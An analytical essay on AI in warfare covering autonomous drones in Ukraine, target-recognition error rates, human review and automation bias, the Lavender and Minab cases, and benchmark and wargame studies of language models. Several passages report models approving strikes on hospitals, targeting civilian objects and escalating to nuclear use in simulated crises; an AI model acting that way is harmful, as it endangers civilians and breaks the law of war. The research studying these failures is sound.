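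Ukraine has a comparable weapon, the Hornet. Crews launch it towards an area that may be more than 100 miles away, and it then identifies and tracks targets itself, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Its developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Analysts credit it with more accurate strikes on supply routes, but soldiers and civilians are hard to tell apart there because both use vans and trucks. A photograph with Axe's article shows a Hornet about to hit a van. A hit rate does not measure the share of struck vehicles that were military objectives, which is what matters legally.

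Small Wars Journal reports, with the caution "if true", a one-off test in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Drones with such instructions don't have to tell one target from another, so using them complies with the rule of distinction only where everyone and everything present is a lawful target. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to the journal, but it is unclear how much they require a Hornet's crew to approve.

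### What machines recognise well and badly

Software has a clear advantage when there are only seconds to decide. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes gun turrets near Kyiv that fire at jet-powered drones on their final approach. As with Phalanx, the targets are fast, and few civilian objects resemble them.

Software can also watch for hours without tiring and use sensors that people lack. One American drone in Ukraine carries a thermal camera that helps operators tell whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. CSIS reports that drones can now recognise targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Trabucco and Heller cite, argues that a machine has no life to protect, so it can move closer and gather more information where a frightened soldier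 would shoot. But designers have to choose to use this advantage. A one-way drone with a nearly empty battery cannot wait, and somebody must have decided in advance whether it then attacks or crashes.

The best-known comparison of people and software at identifying ordinary military vehicles is now old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, whose score fell below 30% in snow. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that the Pentagon has since expanded Maven across its regional and functional commands. Developers also have far more training material. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that one company plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. The 60%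 figure therefore probably understates what current software can do. The drop in snow remains relevant because it shows that an average score can hide much worse performance in some conditions.

Civilian status is harder for a machine to identify than vehicle type because it often has no fixed appearance. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that sensors may show that something is a human being but not much else, and that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, has separate categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans and trucks, but a civilian car may be carrying soldiers and a military truck may be carrying the wounded.

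Intent is even harder to judge. Trabucco and Heller use a real incident in Afghanistan as a test case. American soldiers mistook the sickles of women cutting grass for guns, killed one of the women and injured four. Earlier attacks on patrols there would not have made software more likely to identify a threat, unless its designers had built in that expectation. But the software would still have had to recognise cutting grass as farm work, and a library of weapons and vehicles would not have helped.

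Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood doubt that autonomous weapons can reliably tell when a fighter is *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for example through surrender or injury). Trabucco and Heller reply that the legal test is a clear outward sign, such as a white flag or raised hands, and that software could learn to recognise these. They are probably right about the plainest signs, though a wounded man lying still can look much like one taking aim. The software would also have to keep checking for surrender until impact. The Fourth Law's module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, and a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover 450 metres in about 16 seconds. A soldier could drop his rifle and raise his hands in that time, but software that only tracks his outline would keep following him.

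Heller makes a similar distinction. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but may not do so in close fighting in dense cities for decades, if ever.

### The same accuracy in a town and in a desert

The number of civilians present matters as much as the quality of the software. Trabucco and Heller cite a commercial security scanner, PatScan, that can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy, and they see an obvious military use for it. A doorway is an easy setting because people pass through it at a known distance. Carrying a weapon also does not always make someone a fighter. But suppose a drone could identify fighters in a town with the same accuracy.

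Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 people are fighters, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. On average, it flags 47.5 of the fighters. It also flags 5% of the 950 civilians, another 47.5 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

If 950 of 1,000 vehicles in open desert are enemy tanks and 50 are civilian trucks, a classifier with the same error rates would flag, on average, 902.5 tanks and 2.5 trucks. Nearly every vehicle it flagged would be a tank.

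| | Fighters in a town | Tanks in a desert |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets among 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Lawful targets flagged | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Civilians or civilian trucks flagged | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 99.7% |

For 99% of the classifier's flags in the town to be correct, the share of civilians it wrongly flags would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 2,000. A commander who knows a classifier's accuracy but not the mix of people or vehicles in the area therefore knows little about how many civilians an attack would hit.

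Confidence scores have the same weakness. Suppose that half of the people in the training images were fighters, and that 95% of the people who scored 0.95 were fighters, which is odds of 19 to 1. In the town, civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1. The two ratios cancel out, so a person who scores 0.95 there has a 50% chance of being a fighter.

A soldier with the same error rates would do no better, and the anxious police officers in Nieuwenhuys's experiment were wrong more often than this classifier. A second check can help either the soldier or the classifier if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Another test that is right 95% of the time, applied to the 95 people already flagged, would leave about 45 fighters and two civilians flagged. But a second test or a human reviewer using the same blurred image may repeat the first mistake.

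### How recognition fails

The example assumed that the classifier works as well in the town as it did in testing. Bo doubts that this is a safe assumption in war, because an accuracy rate describes one sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. Maven's score in snow is one example. Another is Zvook, a Ukrainian network that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the system. A classifier may also give a high confidence score to an object unlike any it was trained on. If it was trained only on tanks, trucks and artillery, it may label an unfamiliar farm machine as whichever of these it most resembles.

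An enemy can create such conditions on purpose. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. CSIS says that AI can identify decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. AI may spot decoys better at some times than at others, because each side adapts and developers have to keep retraining their software. An attacker fooled by an inflatable tank mostly just wastes a drone. Fighters who dress as civilians put real civilians at greater risk, because designers may respond by making the software quicker to treat people in ordinary clothes as fighters. Trabucco and Heller point out that fighters have deceived human opponents in this way for centuries.

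The training data may also be biased. Bo notes that people label the examples and choose the features that software learns from, so the software can learn their errors. For example, if a crew wrongly recorded a farmer's truck as a military one, the software may learn that label as correct. Combat footage also mostly shows what crews chose to film or attack. If it includes little ordinary traffic, the software has few chances to learn what not to attack.

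Heller accepts that these are serious criticisms but replies that soldiers are biased too, and that machines are easier to improve. Engineers can train software on far more situations than any soldier could practise, and they don't need to simulate the fear of death. This is a good argument about errors that engineers know of, but in war they may never learn that the driver of a destroyed truck was a civilian, and so can't correct the error.

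Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 5% chance of mistaking a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. On average five will make the mistake, and a comrade may stop some of them. If 100 drones running identical software meet the same vehicle in similar light, they will tend to make the same choice, so in the extreme case either all of them attack or none do. The long-run average could still be five mistaken attacks, but the worst case would be 100 at once. Shared software also makes repairs faster. Zvook's engineers can update all their sensors remotely once they have retrained the system, though a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

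Marco Sassòli, a legal scholar, has suggested letting weapons attack on their own only targets in categories that are unquestionably lawful to attack. The software would still have to recognise those categories correctly, so Trabucco and Heller overstate the benefit when they say this would essentially guarantee compliance with the rule of distinction. But the restriction would keep autonomous weapons from making the judgements they are worst at. The base-rate example suggests also limiting where they may be used.

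### Language models and the law of war

Armed forces are also testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for analysing intelligence and drafting plans. Unlike image classifiers, these models can describe a rule such as proportionality. When researchers test them on IHL, the results depend heavily on the task.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for plainly unlawful help, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them. Requests this obvious are the easiest test, and real ones are likely to be less blunt.

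*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81% to 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive, so a model can choose it without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

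*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model recommended a course of action, and the main measure was the share of legal constraints that its recommendations respected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 92.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop in the field scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. The most common violation across all models was disproportionate force.

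Models did worse in conditions closer to combat. Compressing one small model to run on weaker hardware cut its legal score from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for tactical quality in open terrain but 0.80 in cities. Its overall tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the tactical information. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction, much as the Americans did in Kunduz and Kabul. Asking models to reason step by step raised legal scores by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

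Small differences between these scores, such as the gap between 92.0% and 88.5%, could be marking error. Three language models marked the answers against checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also among the models tested. In a sample of 27 scenarios, their marks matched those of human experts between 85% and 93% of the time. The gap between the large and small models is too wide to be marking error. Developers have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026, so the top scores are probably out of date.

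A model that knows the rules may still break them over a longer exercise. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which models controlled countries and chose their actions over several turns. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%, and their tolerance for civilian casualties rose as the crises went on. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, scored 95.4% and 94.1% on the written test by Johns and colleagues. The contrast is a reason to distrust high scores on written tests, although these models are now old and no military had adapted them for its own use.

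Even the harder tests don't show how models compare with people. Li and colleagues tested only models, so a legal score of 92% could be better or worse than experienced officers would get on the same scenarios.

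## Do people and machines together decide better than either alone?

Most armed forces want to use both soldiers and software, reasoning that people and machines make different mistakes and can catch each other's. They sometimes do, but a team can also perform worse than the machine alone while still outperforming the people alone.

### The centaur argument

Paul Scharre has made the best-known case for combining people and machines, which he calls "centaur warfighting" after the creature of Greek myth with a human head and a horse's body. *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes his claim that the best systems "will combine human and machine intelligence to create hybrid cognitive architectures". In a Conversations on Strategy discussion with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he presents this combination as an alternative to thinking about machines that operate on their own.

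The case for combining people and machines is that they fail in different ways. Machines often beat people at narrow tasks, but an essay in War on the Rocks calls them "brittle" because they can fail badly outside the conditions they were programmed for. People are less precise but cope better with ambiguity and surprise. The essay's model for combining the two is advanced chess, in which a person and a program choose moves together. Garry Kasparov promoted it after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue.

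Scharre's 2016 article on centaur warfighting distinguishes three roles for a person. An *essential operator* does something the weapon cannot work without, such as steering a drone or recognising a tank on a blurred screen. A *moral agent* judges whether using force is appropriate, even against a correctly identified target. A *fail-safe* watches for malfunctions or changed circumstances and stops the attack if necessary. Engineers can automate the first role and leave the others to people. A Ukrainian pilot whose drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres is no longer an essential operator during that stretch, but could still call off the attack if the tank's crew surrendered and the link to the drone still worked.

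Better software reduces the need for a human as essential operator, but it does not replace the human as moral agent, whose task depends on values as well as accuracy. Whether people make good fail-safes is a question for evidence, and the precedent of chess is discouraging, because programs are now so much stronger than any player that a human partner has little to add.

Sparrow and Adam Henschke also doubt that people will stay in charge of the team. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), they expect AI to direct many people in important areas of warfare, instead of one person directing many robots. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

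### Better than people, worse than the best

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. It compared results using Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that a test scored in errors and a test scored in minutes can be put on the same scale. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone in each experiment, the people or the AI.

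When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can recognise bad advice, while people who are worse at it than the machine overrule good advice.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means that the average team scores higher than only about 36% of the scores of whichever was better alone. Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, and the agents may have misread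 some papers. Still, the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts how a targeting team would perform. Still, going by the analyses, an army that compares officers with and without new software will usually find an improvement. It won't know whether the officers made the software's answers better or worse, because the comparison doesn't test the software alone.

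The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests dividing the work instead of having both judge the same picture. For example, software could search hours of video for vehicles while analysts establish who uses a building.

### When a second look adds errors

A person who carefully reviews a machine's answers can add more errors than they remove. Suppose software judges whether each of 100 vehicles is military and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer checks every answer and corrects 3 of the 10 errors, but also wrongly reverses 5% of the 90 correct answers, which is 4.5 on average. Together they make an average of 10 − 3 + 4.5 = 11.5 errors, compared with 10 for the machine alone.

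On average, this reviewer reverses more right answers than wrong ones, because the machine gives nine right answers for every wrong one and the reviewer is only six times as likely to reverse a given wrong answer as a given right one.

To generalise, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The team's error rate is

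e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if

c / f > (1 − e) / e

The left side measures how well the reviewer tells the machine's errors from its correct answers, and the right side is the odds that the machine is right. The table shows the results when the same reviewer, who corrects 30% of errors and makes 5% of correct answers wrong, checks machines of different accuracy.

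| Machine's errors in 100 cases | c / f needed for review to help | Errors after this reviewer (c / f = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | more than 1.5 | 31 |
| 30 | more than 2.3 | 24.5 |
| 10 | more than 9 | 11.5 |
| 1 | more than 99 | 5.65 |

This reviewer helps only if the machine is wrong more than one time in seven. If a military keeps the same review while its software improves, the review could therefore become harmful even if nobody becomes less careful.

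The formula counts all errors equally, but in war some are worse than others. Suppose the machine recommends attacking 50 of the 100 vehicles and sparing the other 50, and is wrong about 5 in each group. The reviewer can cancel attacks but not order new ones. On average, the reviewer cancels 1.5 wrongful attacks and 2.25 lawful ones. Total errors rise from 10 to 10.75, but wrongful attacks fall from 5 to 3.5. The army gives up three lawful targets for every two civilian vehicles it spares, which many people would think worthwhile. This is a good argument for limiting reviewers to a veto, but the benefit could disappear if commanders relied on the review and let the software propose targets on weaker evidence.

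### How readily people follow bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. After five practice rounds, each person saw pictures of ten partly obscured aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

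Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

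This is encouraging, but cadets are not serving officers, and a few bonus marks put them under far less pressure than combat would. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cannot show that military training caused the difference. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and recommend repeating the test with mid-career and senior officers.

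The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the public did. That probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. Their total of 516 rounds is also close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets should have had an AI adviser (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer. So the study does not show how often cadets overrule a machine that is right, which is the *f* in the formula above.

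An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The formula requires reviewers to become more discerning as machines improve, but if this finding holds in war, they will catch a smaller share of errors.

### What the Air Force tested

The US Air Force has tested planning software with serving personnel in a series of experiments called DASH. The second took place in Las Vegas in August 2025. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. According to the US Department of War, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and these were about as accurate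 as people's.

Nellis Air Force Base reported that in the third experiment, people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and the best software reached 97%. This compares the best software with typical human performance, so it probably overstates the machines' advantage, but a gap of 49 percentage points is still hard to dismiss.

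These figures compare machines with people. To test teaming, the Air Force would also need to report how often officers using the software chose a bad plan, and whether they would have done better by accepting its first suggestion. The number of options could also be a problem. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. In one DASH 2 case, only 70% of a program's recommendations were valid before a fix that would have raised the figure above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 options would be bad, and an officer would need 50 minutes to review all 300 at ten seconds each. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account than the official releases.

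### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people wrongly distrusting a machine. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

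The US Navy's 1988 investigation supports the narrower claim that the machine had the right data. The ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military code, and he fired based on their reports. It is doubtful, though, that Aegis gave the crew a clear answer. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so somebody had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen to notice the climb. It is still debatable how much of the error to blame on stress and how much on the display.

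During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries relied on incorrect information from their systems and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the returning Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

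The ministry's inquiry found several causes, including the criteria that the Patriot used to classify missiles and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider view of air traffic. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising general threats, not on spotting false alarms. Telling crews to trust their machines more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot error more likely.

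### Lavender in Gaza

The output of Lavender, an Israeli software system used in the Gaza war, is disputed. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

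The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Based on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

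That would make commanders responsible for the threshold, but it would not show that the reviews were effective. If officers only checked that the target was a man, they would have caught almost none of the errors that mattered, because a male civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass. At the reported error rate, up to 3,700 people could have passed this way. If analysts examined each target independently, they may have removed many of these errors. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, or how often, without the records of individual decisions.

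### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Its account relies on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. The investigation's findings were still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

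The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

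The site was therefore listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and now does much more than recognise objects. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that in Iran the system combined intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. On this account, Maven passed on an old human error, and nothing in the account suggests that image-recognition software mistook the school for a base.

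People then missed several chances to catch the error. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With Maven, staff prepared target lists in minutes rather than the hours it once took. The officials said some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This looks like an omission error caused by automation bias, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. The experiment with the West Point cadets could not test for such errors.

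The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether a review would have found the problem.

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that the function has already caught some.

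Maven also uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models or what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought it had been followed. Anthropic cannot confirm this without records of how the military used Claude. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a person made the final decision. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported early on that Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting the target.

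*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), however, cites former military officials who said in March 2026 that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. AI might even have prevented the strike, because it could have found the school by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet.

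This is compatible with most of the later account. Both trace the disaster to human records that were wrong before Maven processed them, but they differ over whether relying on Maven deprived the staff of a chance to notice the error. It may have, but people working more slowly had also missed the error for years, so more time alone might not have saved the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Having a person make the final decision also does not show that there was a real check, since an officer who saw only the old classification would have had no reason to refuse.

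### What a useful check requires

Reviewers have the least time when the stakes are highest. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight corrects fewer errors in a crisis because people must decide quickly with incomplete information. Software could relieve the pressure if staff spent the hours it saved on checking targets. Jack Shanahan, who once directed Project Maven, worries that ambitious officers will use those hours to make more decisions instead of better ones. The first day of the war in Iran suggests that he is right. Using software to reduce staff also leaves fewer people to notice that something is wrong. Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match, with only 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000.

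Extra time for review helps little without independent information. Officers could have studied the Minab record all day and found it consistent, but they could have discovered the error within minutes by checking a recent photograph. A machine can also provide the second source. Palantir's new function could serve as a check if it draws on data that did not produce the original recommendation.

The cadets' results suggest that training can help people resist bad advice, but the Patriot crew had training too. Crews need practice, with feedback, both on cases where the machine is wrong and on cases where it is right, or they may learn to trust or distrust it in every case. They also need to know what the software does not check. If people at Central Command had been told that Maven did not check whether intelligence was current, they might not have expected it to. The evidence on the software's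 own explanations is mixed. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse. None of the experiments described here tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning and examples. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and then a sceptical officer would make little difference. At Central Command, a review by the civilian-harm team was customary but not mandatory, so planners could skip it. A stronger rule would let a reviewer put a target on hold because of reasonable doubt, without having to prove that it was civilian.

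A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot meet most of these conditions, and requiring them to approve each shot could get people killed without preventing many mistakes. People then have to protect civilians earlier, by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates and what it can attack.

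## Should machines have a part in decisions to start or escalate a war?

Leaders deciding whether to go to war usually have far more time than a ship's crew under missile attack, so a machine's speed helps them much less. The main exception is a warning of nuclear attack, which could leave a president only minutes to decide.

Machines are also harder to train or test for decisions about war than for decisions about targets. Governments rarely choose between war and peace, every case is different, and no nuclear-armed state has ever had to answer a nuclear attack. The outcome of a past decision is poor evidence of whether it was sound, because luck can make a reckless threat work or a careful policy fail. Often there is no correct answer for a machine to learn. Whether an island is worth a war, for example, depends on what a country's people value and how much they will risk. A wrong choice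 may also be impossible to undo once the enemy has responded.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that strategists already use such systems for advice. Researchers have therefore begun to test what large language models do in imaginary crises.

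### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, and each had a hidden score between −95 and 1,000. The side that acted higher on the ladder gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

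Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. That figure may be slightly too high, because he counts any action scoring 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out nuclear war.

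No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a deadline, where it reached the 450 mark only 17% of the time and lost to both rivals. When a deadline made defeat final, it reached that mark in every game and won six out of eight. A military that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate.

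The rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. Whatever the opponent did, a more escalatory action brought more territory that turn, and only combat losses, accidents and the risk of mutual destruction counted against it. Threats against cities earned little until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models could not see the scores, but they saw the results after each turn. In one scenario, the models were also told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and this was the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, reports that 46 accidents occurred across the 21 games and that Payne's totals for each model's actions include them. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

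### The first experiments

Payne's games followed two experiments with models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put one model at a time in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. They calculated an escalation score by adding up points for every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike.

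In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once justifying a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." This difference suggests that training matters a great deal. However, most of the increases in score between the start and end of the games could have been due to chance, and no people played the same game for comparison.

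*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a wargame. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Halfway through the game, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Three models played the same game by simulating teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

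In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But among teams that began with de-escalation, 86% of GPT-4o's teams took aggressive action in the second round, compared with 65% of human teams. The models were also poor at imitating particular people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did.

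### Does the model escalate, or does the game?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game that at first went very differently from Payne's. Two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models running them set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

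That suggests the goal was the cause, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say which of the differences from Payne's game mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. Both could be right. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately, which would be an inexpensive way to find out. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes simulations whose results contrast with Payne's. Nuclear strikes were usually limited, and the most common endings included stalemates and pauses.

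*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, used separate questions instead of a game. Eight models were given 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them between 8% and 22% of the time.

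This conflicts with Payne's 95% less than it seems to, because his figure is a share of games, each with many decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions across both sides. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). A small risk per decision can therefore become large over a long crisis. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's rules, his models or pressure from an opponent.

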